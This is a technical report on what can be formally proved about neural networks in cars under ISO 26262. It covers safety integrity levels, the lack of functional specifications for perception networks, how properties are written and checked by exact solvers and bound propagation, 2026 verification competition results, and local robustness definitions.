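# What can be formally proved about automotive neural networks that have no functional specification

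## Formal verification in ISO 26262 and the missing specification

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It covers how carmakers and their suppliers should develop electrical and electronic systems whose malfunction could injure people, from the first hazard analysis to the scrapping of the vehicle. For software at its two most demanding levels, it recommends formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every input it may receive, not just the inputs someone chose to test.

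Formal verification needs a requirement to prove. Cars now use neural networks to detect pedestrians or to steer from camera images. These are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts on examples. Engineers use them largely because nobody can write the rules by hand, so the networks start without a functional specification, which would state the correct output for every permitted input.

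### From hazard to software requirement

Part 6 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (second edition, 2018), covers software. The standard applies to series-production vehicles other than mopeds, and to hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. It does not cover how well a system performs when nothing has gone wrong. A separate standard, on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with harm that occurs without a malfunction, for instance because an algorithm has reached its limits. A detector that runs as trained but misses a person in a dark coat does not fit neatly under either standard. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, noted that the separate standard, then in draft, had no software development requirements comparable to those of Part 6, so they took Part 6 as their starting point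 for machine learning.

The rigour that Part 6 demands depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook from the engineering software company Ansys, reproduces the tables that determine it. Analysts first identify hazardous events, each a vehicle malfunction paired with a driving situation. They rate the severity of the possible injuries from S0 to S3, the exposure from E0 to E4, and the controllability from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the driver and others nearby could hardly avert the harm. Exposure measures how common the driving situation is, not how often the malfunction occurs. Analysts must disregard any planned safety mechanisms when rating an event. If any rating is zero, the event needs no ASIL. For the rest, a table of 36 combinations gives a level from A (lowest) to D (highest),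 or "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough.

The ASIL in each of the table's 36 cells matches the sum of the three class numbers: ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Suppose that an emergency braking function brakes hard for no reason on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Analysts who judge that someone could die (S3), that motorway driving is common (E4) and that nobody could avoid the collision (C3) arrive at ASIL D. If they think the situation is normally controllable (C2), they arrive at ASIL C. Only one combination leads to D and three lead to C, so the recommendation of formal verification applies to four of the 36 cells, though automated braking and steering can easily fall into them.

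For each hazardous event, the developers then write a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the vehicle with the same ASIL as the event. They refine the goal into functional safety requirements and these into technical ones, which they allocate to hardware and software. Part 6 covers the software development that follows, which engineers draw as a V. Developers work down from software safety requirements through the software architecture to the design and coding of units, the small pieces that engineers can test on their own. They then work back up through unit verification and integration to tests of the complete embedded software. On the way down, each requirement inherits its ASIL from the one above unless the developers split it between elements under the rules of Part 9, and every refinement must be checkable against the previous step.

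### The grade of formal verification

The 2018 edition of Part 6 lists formal verification in Table 4, on verifying the software architecture, and Table 7, on verifying software units. Each method in these tables has a grade for each ASIL. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
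|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification of the architecture | o | o | + | + |
| Formal verification of units | o | o | + | + |
| Semi-formal verification of units | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Inspection of units | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis of units | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Requirements-based tests of units | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |

ISO 26262 never grades formal verification above a single plus ("recommended"). The first edition, which numbered its tables differently, gave formal verification of the software architecture the same grade at ASIL C and D, according to AbsInt, a maker of code-analysis tools.

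Clause 4.3, which explains how to read the tables, determines how far a single plus binds a developer. If a table numbers its entries 1, 2, 3, the developer must apply every recommended and highly recommended method, or substitute another and give a rationale. If the entries are numbered 1a, 1b, 1c, they are alternatives, and the developer must apply an appropriate combination of methods from the table or outside it. The developer should prefer methods with a higher grade, and must give a rationale showing that the chosen combination, or single method, complies with the table's requirement.

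Formal verification is entry 1e in both tables, so it is an alternative. A supplier can comply fully with Part 6 for ASIL D software without using it, provided that inspection, semi-formal verification, static analysis and testing together support a convincing rationale.

The supplier has much less freedom over what the methods in the table must show. Clause 9 requires evidence that each unit's implementation fulfils the software requirements allocated to it and contains no undesired functionality. No method can produce that evidence without requirements to check the implementation against.

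### What a proof about conventional software proves

The Ansys handbook follows an automatic emergency braking function that includes a radar tracker. The tracker receives clusters of radar points and maintains a list of the objects they seem to come from, called tracks. Its software requirements include that the list holds up to five active tracks and that the software adds a track when a new cluster matches no existing one. A cluster matches a track if its centre lies within a fixed association distance of the track's predicted position.

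Both translate into mathematics with little effort. Write T for the set of tracks before a processing cycle and T′ for the set after it, p(t) for the predicted centre of track t, c for the centre of a new cluster, and d for the association distance. Then the requirements become:

- |T′| ≤ 5
- if ‖c − p(t)‖ > d for every t in T, then T′ contains a track at c

These statements specify what the software must do for every possible radar input, including inputs that no test engineer would think of. They conflict if five tracks exist and an unmatched cluster arrives, unless another requirement determines which track to drop. Attempting a proof reveals such conflicts, and an engineer then has to decide what the tracker should do.

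The handbook describes how to do the proof. Developers build a formal model of the software's states and the transitions between them, and write the properties the software should satisfy. A tool then explores the possible states and, if a property fails, returns a sequence of inputs that violates it.

NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes one of the company's development processes, which applies formal verification directly to source code written in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language. Engineers write as many requirements as they can as contracts, which state a precondition that must hold when other code calls a routine and a postcondition that must hold when the routine returns. The tool GNATprove then proves that the code satisfies its contracts. NVIDIA does not test the requirements proved this way because it considers the proof to give enough confidence. Engineers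 inspect and test the requirements they cannot write as contracts. NVIDIA notes that ISO 26262 allows this because the standard recommends formal notations but does not highly recommend them.

In NVIDIA's process, a reviewer checks by hand that the requirements are correct and complete, because GNATprove can only compare the code with what the engineers wrote. If a contract omits a case, GNATprove will accept code that mishandles it. This process works for a radar tracker because a competent reviewer can read the tracker's requirements and judge whether anything is missing.

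### Why a pedestrian detector has no functional specification

A pedestrian-detection network receives a camera image as an array of pixel values and decides whether it contains a pedestrian. A functional specification would have to define the right answer for every possible array. Salay and Czarnecki, following Spanfelner and colleagues, argue that no such specification can exist, because "pedestrian" is a human category. People learn such categories partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part.

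Salay and Czarnecki's attempts to write rules for recognizing pedestrians show how hard the task is. Anything with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is very probably a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair or someone whose head is hidden behind a van. A necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, rules out very little. Writing the rule in formal logic does not help, because applying it to an array of pixels requires defining "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", which are as hard to define as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

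The choice of requirement matters as much as the technology. By their account, "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" has no complete specification, while "detect obstacles within 10 meters" does, and engineers could program it with lidar, radar and signal processing. This slightly overstates the contrast, because someone still has to decide whether a drifting plastic bag counts as an obstacle, though an engineer can write down that decision in terms of size and position. The obstacle requirement is also stronger, because a system that detects every obstacle detects every pedestrian, and it may be enough for simply avoiding people. It is not enough when the car can avoid only one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person.

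A network that steers from camera images also lacks a functional specification. Most views of a road allow several acceptable steering angles, and no formula derives any of them from the pixels.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set, even one with millions of correctly labeled images, cannot serve as the specification, chiefly because it is finite and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the car will meet. A useful specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. A lookup table that stored every training image with its label and returned "no pedestrian" for everything else would match the training set perfectly, but it would be lethal on a road because it would miss every pedestrian in a new image. Training cannot count as verification either, because it fits the network to those same examples. The network may also learn incidental details of the data, the data may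 contain few dangerous situations because they are rare in traffic, and streets may change after engineers collect the data.

Measured error rates do not fit Part 6 well either. A very low failure rate is acceptable for hardware because nobody can eliminate random faults. But programmers can remove software errors on known inputs, and Salay and Czarnecki read the 2011 edition as making each failed test case a serious finding at every ASIL. Trained networks routinely get some test images wrong.

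Khlaaf and Ryan draw a harsher conclusion in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York. They regard formal verification as promising for well-specified systems, the sort that could equally be programmed in C. They think specifications for camera and lidar perception are unbounded and do not lend themselves to provable constraints. Salay and Czarnecki are less pessimistic. They recommend that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, one that constrains the output without fixing it for each input, and also set requirements for the data. Khlaaf and Ryan's view is too strong if a tool can prove a useful constraint on a perception network.

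### How many of the methods survive

Salay and Czarnecki also tried to put a number on the damage. They went through the verification and testing methods in Part 6 and asked of each whether developers could still apply it under two adverse conditions. In one, there is no specification but people can read and follow the implementation. In the other, there is a specification but the implementation is opaque, as the weights of a neural network are. For each ASIL a they then calculated

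S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over all methods m of the given type. C(m) is 1 if the method remains applicable and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is the weight of the method: 2 if it is highly recommended at that ASIL and 1 if it is recommended. The published scores are averages over the four ASILs, which differ little from one another (the standard deviation is 0.03 at most).

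| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, opaque implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of both the verification and the testing methods, counted by weight, are unusable. An opaque implementation hardly affects testing, which needs only inputs and expected outputs, but it rules out three quarters of verification, because walk-throughs and inspections require a person to read the work. If a pedestrian classifier were readable, a reviewer could still spot bad logic without a specification, since everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like.

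The weighting gives formal verification little influence on the scores. With the same weights, the fourteen methods in the 2018 table for units total 23 at ASIL D, of which formal verification contributes 1. It contributes nothing at ASIL A or B. The scores therefore measure how a missing specification affects the whole set of checks in Part 6, and they give little information about formal verification in particular.

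A pedestrian network has both defects, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. Their figures still bound it, if a method that tolerates each defect separately also tolerates the two together. The surviving share cannot exceed the smaller score in each column, so at most 0.26 of verification is left. For testing, between 0.49 and 0.52 is left, because the missing specification removes 0.48 and the opaque implementation can remove only another 0.03.

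These numbers are approximate because each C(m) is a yes-or-no judgement by two researchers, while methods often remain partly usable. Requirements-based testing, for example, still works for whatever a partial specification covers. The estimate also uses the first edition of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), which ISO has since withdrawn. The list of methods for units has changed little. The 2018 table merges two older tables, adds pair programming and seems to rename one kind of analysis, so a recount would probably give a similar result, though the second decimal place is unreliable. Salay and Czarnecki's judgement about formal verification is more dated. They thought that it, too, suffers when the implementation is opaque, because someone must interpret the results, but programs that verify neural networks calculate directly with the weights, which no person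 has to understand.

### Networks that work on measured quantities

Some automotive networks take a few physical quantities as input instead of pixels and return another, and engineers can specify more about these. For example, a network might compute a braking demand from the car's speed and its distance to a stationary obstacle. Stopping within a distance s from a speed v requires a constant deceleration of v²/(2s), which is 4 metres per second squared for a speed of 20 metres per second and a distance of 50 metres. An engineer can therefore state a minimum demand for every combination of distance and speed at which the function should act. The formula does not specify how much harder the car may brake, so it is not a functional specification, but every term in it has a unit and a meaning.

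A network that estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery also has a correct answer, which a laboratory can measure. But a new cell and a worn one can produce the same voltage, current and temperature while holding different amounts of charge, so readings from a single moment do not determine the correct output. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of such an estimator, treats most machine-learning models as too opaque for inspection or formal methods to determine whether they meet their safety requirements. It turns instead to testing, with searches that use the model's gradients to generate test cases, repeated training on different divisions of the data, and sampling aimed at regions where errors are more likely.

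Formal methods can prove properties of some neural networks, as work in aviation shows. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts how Reluplex, the first solver of its type built specifically for deep neural networks, proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The networks were small, and the computation the method needs grows exponentially with network size. They were as opaque as any other neural network, but the proofs were possible because the inputs were quantities such as distances, angles and speeds, which can be used to define a dangerous encounter. The 2026 paper goes beyond selected properties and aims to verify agreement with a complete avoidance policy over the entire input space, which its method divides into discrete steps. That policy is a complete functional specification.

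Cases like this fit poorly with the first rule Salay and Czarnecki propose for machine learning in cars, under which developers would first assess whether a safety requirement needs a learned component. If the requirement can be completely specified, they should use conventional programming instead. The rule would normally exclude a fully specified network, although engineers may still want one because it takes up far less memory than the table of decisions it reproduces. The networks that pass are those whose requirements nobody can specify completely. The pedestrian detector is the extreme case, and the battery estimator falls somewhere between it and a fully specified network.

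## How a property is written and proved

A partial specification can be used in formal verification only if a program can check it. Researchers therefore write each constraint as a property, a precise statement that must hold for every input in a stated set. A program called a verifier takes a trained network and a property, and either proves the property, finds a counterexample or fails to decide.

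### The basic form

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define a property as a pair of sets. The network f turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, X is the input set, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The network has the property if

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

A single input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample and refutes the property. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write the same property using a precondition P and a postcondition Q, where P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x.

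The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance are an example in which the inputs are measured quantities. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter between two aircraft and scores five advisories, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict". The network advises the one with the lowest score. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For this property, X is a range for each of the five measurements, and Y contains every list of scores in which some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict".

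X is much harder to write for camera images. Ideally it would contain exactly the images that the camera will deliver in operation, but as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, that set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a collection of small regions around the images in a data set, which is why so many published properties of image networks concern the region around one known image.

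Y can also be hard to define. The minimum braking demand v²/(2s), for speed v and distance s, changes with the input, so no fixed Y expresses it. Salay and Czarnecki solve this by letting the postcondition refer to the input as well as the output. If a verifier accepts only a fixed Y, engineers can add a step to the network that computes f(v, s) − v²/(2s), and then prove that the result is never negative. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that use this method. One passes the inputs of an aircraft taxiing controller through to its output layer. The other builds the sines and cosines of power-grid equations into the network.

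### Properties that compare two inputs

Some requirements say nothing about any single output. If a braking demand must never fall as speed rises, an engineer can find a violation only by comparing two runs of the network. Boetius and Leue call such a requirement a hyperproperty. X now contains pairs of inputs, and the condition covers both inputs and both outputs:

for every pair (x, x′) in X, the combination (x, x′, f(x), f(x′)) is in Y.

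For braking, X would contain the pairs (x, x′) in which the distance is the same and x′ has the higher speed, and Y would require f(x′) ≥ f(x).

X is easy to get wrong. The definition of monotonicity that Boetius and Leue print, for an output that must not rise with input i, requires only that input i be at least as large in x′ as in x. The usual definition also holds the other inputs fixed. Without that condition, any two input vectors with the same value of input i form a valid pair in either order, so their outputs must be equal, and the network could respond only to input i.

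Global robustness has a similar problem, which Boetius and Leue do discuss. Suppose the property requires any two images within a small distance of each other to receive the same class. A chain of small changes can connect any two images, such as a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty road. The class may not change at any step, so the network must give every image the same class. Boetius and Leue describe two solutions. The property can limit how much the scores change instead of requiring the same class, or the network can have an extra output that marks an input as too close to a boundary to trust.

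Ordinary verifiers can handle hyperproperties if engineers place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. A small auxiliary network in front generates the valid input pairs, and another behind computes whether the condition holds. Engineers construct both auxiliary networks by hand, so they are exact. The combined network has twice as many inputs and neurons, and limits computed separately for each copy don't capture how the copies' values change together. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this by dividing the problem at "relational" neurons, which link the two runs, instead of at individual ones.

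Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for properties, needed special tooling to express a comparison between two runs. Cordeiro and colleagues give a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, and the user had to write its negation by hand. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows several networks in one property.

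### Classifications of properties

Salay and Czarnecki list the kinds of partial specification that could serve in cars. The most general is the pre- and postcondition, which must allow at least one output for each legal input and may allow many. For a classifier F that answers yes or no, they add two special forms:

- a sufficient condition C: if input I satisfies C, then F(I) = yes
- a necessary condition C: if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies C

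If C is a necessary condition, every input that fails C must get the answer "no", so both forms fix the output on part of the input space. For pedestrians, both forms still need a description of C in terms of pixels, which is the grounding problem again.

Two of Salay and Czarnecki's other forms avoid describing the pedestrian. An equivariant is a pair of functions g and g′ such that F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)) for every I, so a stated change to the input changes the output in a matching way. If g′ leaves the output alone, so that F(g(I)) = F(I), the change g is an invariant. They give the example of moving the content of an image one pixel to the right, which should not affect whether it shows a pedestrian. Taken literally, this fails for the same reason as global robustness. After enough moves the pedestrian has left the picture, but the equation still requires a "yes", so the property needs an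 input set of images in which the pedestrian stays in view.

Cordeiro and colleagues sort properties into three classes. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, depend only on distances between inputs, not on what the inputs mean. Hyperproperties give guarantees for any input, not just those near known data. Domain-specific properties, such as those for ACAS Xu, depend on what the inputs mean. The classes overlap. For example, a rule that braking must not decrease as speed increases compares two runs and depends on what speed means.

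There is also an international standard on formal methods for neural networks of all kinds, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It names four properties:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change.
- Relevance is the ranking of the inputs by their effect on the output.
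- Reachability concerns whether an AI system acting in an environment can get into a given set of states.

A network is more stable when it is less sensitive, so a proof that its output varies by at most some amount can be used for both properties. ISO/IEC requires a stability criterion to state the domain, the range of outputs and the expected property. The criterion must hold over the whole domain, not just for a set of examples.

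Researchers have tried to prove five families of properties for automotive networks. Local robustness means that the output stays the same, or nearly so, for all inputs close to a given input. Output bounds are limits on the output, and monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the output, or never raises it. The other two are invariance to physical changes, such as dimmer light, and consistency with geometry and physics. The table approximately matches the five families to the three classifications.

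| Family | Typical form | Salay and Czarnecki | Cordeiro and colleagues | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Every x within ε of x₀ gets the same class as x₀ | Pre- and postcondition | Geometric | Stability |
| Output bounds | a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x in X | Pre- and postcondition | Domain-specific | Sensitivity |
| Monotonicity | If one input rises and the rest stay fixed, f does not fall | No named form | Hyperproperty | Sensitivity |
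| Invariance to physical changes | f(g(x)) = f(x) | Invariant | Geometric near one image, hyperproperty over all images | Stability |
| Geometry and physics | f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), or a formula linking x and f(x) | Equivariant or postcondition | Domain-specific or hyperproperty | Reachability, if the property includes the car's motion |

The table has no row for relevance. A relevance property might be that pixels on the road affect a steering angle more than pixels in the sky.

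### Exact solvers

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let X be the square in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The network computes the distance between its two inputs, so its largest output on X is 1. The property "output at most 1.5" is true and "output at most 0.9" is false, but a verifier has to establish this from the weights.

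*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows how to translate any ReLU network exactly into formulas of linear arithmetic. For each neuron y = ReLU(z), the formulas state that either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. The verifier adds the limits of X and the opposite of the property, here y₁ + y₂ > 1.5. A satisfiability solver then looks for numbers that meet all the conditions. Any such numbers are a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exist, the property holds.

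In the example, if x₁ > x₂, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which cannot exceed 1. If x₂ > x₁, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is x₂ − x₁, which also cannot exceed 1. If the inputs are equal, the output is 0. The output therefore never exceeds 1.5, which proves that limit. For the limit of 0.9, the solver looks for a point where x₁ − x₂ > 0.9 and finds (1, 0), where the output is 1, so the limit does not hold.

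Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

An optimiser then looks for the largest output. If that is at most 1.5, the property holds.

Both approaches are sound, meaning they never report a proof of a false property, and complete, meaning that with enough time they always return a proof or a counterexample. They can be slow, because k undecided neurons can produce 2ᵏ combinations of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so the count could reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good solvers skip most of these combinations. NeuralSAT, for example, records combinations that have already failed and prunes every branch that contains them. But the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Vorobyov and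 Ilyushin (2026) recall in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids checking the cases separately by passing the whole input set through the layers and computing limits on the output. The version that needs the least computation uses intervals. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. In the example, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU output then lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2.

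An upper bound of 2 does not decide whether the output can exceed 1.5. The true maximum is 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and allows both to equal 1 at once, though no input makes this happen. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection with the inputs. If z lies between a negative l and a positive u, a straight line bounds the neuron from above:

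ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

A line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 bounds it from below. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper bounds in the example are:

- ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2
- ReLU(x₂ − x₁) ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

When the verifier adds them, x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1. This proves "output at most 1.5". It neither proves nor refutes "output at most 0.9", since an upper bound may be higher than any output the network produces. A separate search refutes that property with the input (1, 0). Verifiers commonly run such a search first, following the network's gradients towards a violation, because finding a counterexample often takes much less computation than failing to find a proof.

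The relaxation is exact in this example, but it usually leaves a gap, because the region between the lines contains points that the neuron never reaches. Some verifiers narrow the gap by adjusting each neuron's lower slope λ to make the output bound as tight as they can. Bound propagation is still sound, but it is incomplete, so the result is inconclusive when the bounds are too loose.

### Splitting the problem

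Most leading verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the verifier divides the problem into smaller ones, computes bounds for each, and stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. It can divide the problem by input set or by a neuron's state, treating z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate problems.

In the example, cutting the square at x₁ = 0.5 is enough for interval arithmetic to prove the property. On the left half, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5 and x₂ − x₁ is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.5. On the right half, the two bounds are swapped, so the output is again at most 1.5.

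| Method | Upper bound | "Output at most 1.5" | "Output at most 0.9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Interval arithmetic, X cut once | 1.5 | Proved | Undecided |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | Proved | Undecided |
| Exact solver | 1 | Proved | Counterexample (1, 0) |

Cutting the input set works well for networks with few inputs. Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2³⁰⁷² boxes for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) therefore splits on neurons. Once a ReLU neuron is fixed as active or inactive, its function is linear and its relaxation error disappears. The number of subproblems can still grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*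 (2026) notes, and for this reason much of the research concerns which neuron to split next. Graphics processors help a great deal because they can compute bounds for thousands of subproblems at once.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on 30 benchmarks, usually with up to six hours per benchmark, on cloud machines with at most one graphics processor. Each instance was one network with one property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

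The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately minimal entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, first with fixed slopes and then with adjusted ones, but it does not use branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, though it also produced results on fewer benchmarks.

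The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks of very different sizes.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
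| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG-16 but failed on more than a third of the properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. One reason is that a smaller input set leaves fewer neurons undecided, and the VGG-16 properties range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. Transformers also multiply quantities together, which is harder to bound than ReLU.

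Another verifier, ACT, came tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples and warned that the remaining ones may not reveal unsound verifiers, so this result needs an independent check.

Such caution is reasonable because a sound method can still be implemented incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They counted one such answer from the winner and none from Vibecheck, which came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that another program could check.

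Training also affects what a verifier can prove. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers specifically to be verifiable and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing. Training for verifiability also reduces accuracy. On the small CIFAR-10 images, one network classified 83.5% correctly and was proved robust on 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding network classified 57.2% correctly and was proved robust on 35.5%.

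Some benchmarks are closer to driving. For a simplified version of the YOLO object detector, with an input of 52 by 52 pixels, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties. Each states that after any small change to the image, at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. The published description mentions no requirement that the box be in the right place. On a cruise-control benchmark, the same tool proved 34 of the 50 instances and reported counterexamples for the other 16. Two other tools reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance received both a proof and a counterexample, which the competition's rules on rounding errors allow. On the traffic-sign benchmark, no tool proved anything.

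The 2026 competition also introduced properties, written in VNN-LIB 2.0, that compare runs or networks. One concerns the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. All 50 of its instances had counterexamples, so it did not test whether the tools can prove such a property. Another, which judging by its name seems to compare ACAS Xu networks of identical structure, produced 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples.

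### The distance to production networks

Memory is one limit on the size of network that can be verified. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons occupy about 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores any bounds. They divided the work between two graphics processors in two ways. Dividing the computation halved the peak memory on that network, but on deeper ones the bounds became far looser, by as much as 792 on a six-layer network. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. With this method, the verifier also completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 classifier. In the splitting phase, though, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes for each neuron, which this method does not divide.

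Much of the research on exact methods still uses small images. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) reports large speed gains over mixed-integer programming in tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Carmakers seldom publish the architecture of the networks in their production cars, so comparing them with the benchmarks by number of parameters would be guesswork. Image size allows a rough comparison. A one-megapixel colour image contains 3 million values, about 370 times the input of the simplified YOLO and 20 times that of VGG-16. The closest of the competition's benchmarks is the Collins Aerospace network, with 1.2 million inputs. The tools found a counterexample to every property in that benchmark and proved none. A car's detector must also locate objects, and usually does so with a much larger network than the one that replaced YOLO's main image-processing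 layers in the benchmark.

For networks with a handful of measured inputs, such as speed and distance, deciding which properties to write is usually harder than checking them. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance, and the cruise-control benchmark gave similar results.

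## Local robustness: the answer survives small input changes

Most proofs about camera networks concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer for one known image, such as a photograph of a stop sign, holds for every image close to it. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), a paper on estimating position and orientation from images, says that formal verification of neural networks has advanced quickly but still focuses on this property.

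### What has to stay the same

Defining "close" requires a distance measure. Here x is the original image, x′ is a changed version, and ε is the largest distance allowed, called the radius. Most researchers use the maximum norm, ‖x′ − x‖∞, which is the largest change to any single input value. With a radius of 8/255, every colour value of every pixel may change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, all at once and independently. The Euclidean norm, ‖x′ − x‖₂, is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so a given radius allows a large change to a few values or a small change to many. Another measure counts how many values change, regardless of the size of each change. Researchers call the set of images within the radius a ball, although under the maximum norm it is a cube.

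For a classifier, local robustness at x means that

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, give this definition and another that compares the network's answer with the image's label, and treat the two as equivalent. If the label is correct, the two definitions agree only when the network classifies the original image correctly.

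Targeted robustness is a weaker form of local robustness that rules out one particular wrong answer. Grese and Pasareanu use the term in the same University of York guidance as Khlaaf and Ryan. They work on cars that share control with a driver, and their example is a network that predicts whether the driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. A proof could show that no small change to the readings makes the network label a fast driver as slow. The same kind of proof can rule out the reverse mistake, which looks more dangerous because a car that takes a slow driver for a fast one may hand over control too late.

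A regressor returns a number, such as a steering angle, and a tiny change in the image will nearly always change the number a little. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore use two limits:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

For steering, ε is measured in colour steps and δ in degrees. Stating the property doesn't require knowing the correct angle, but someone has to decide how large a deviation the car can tolerate.

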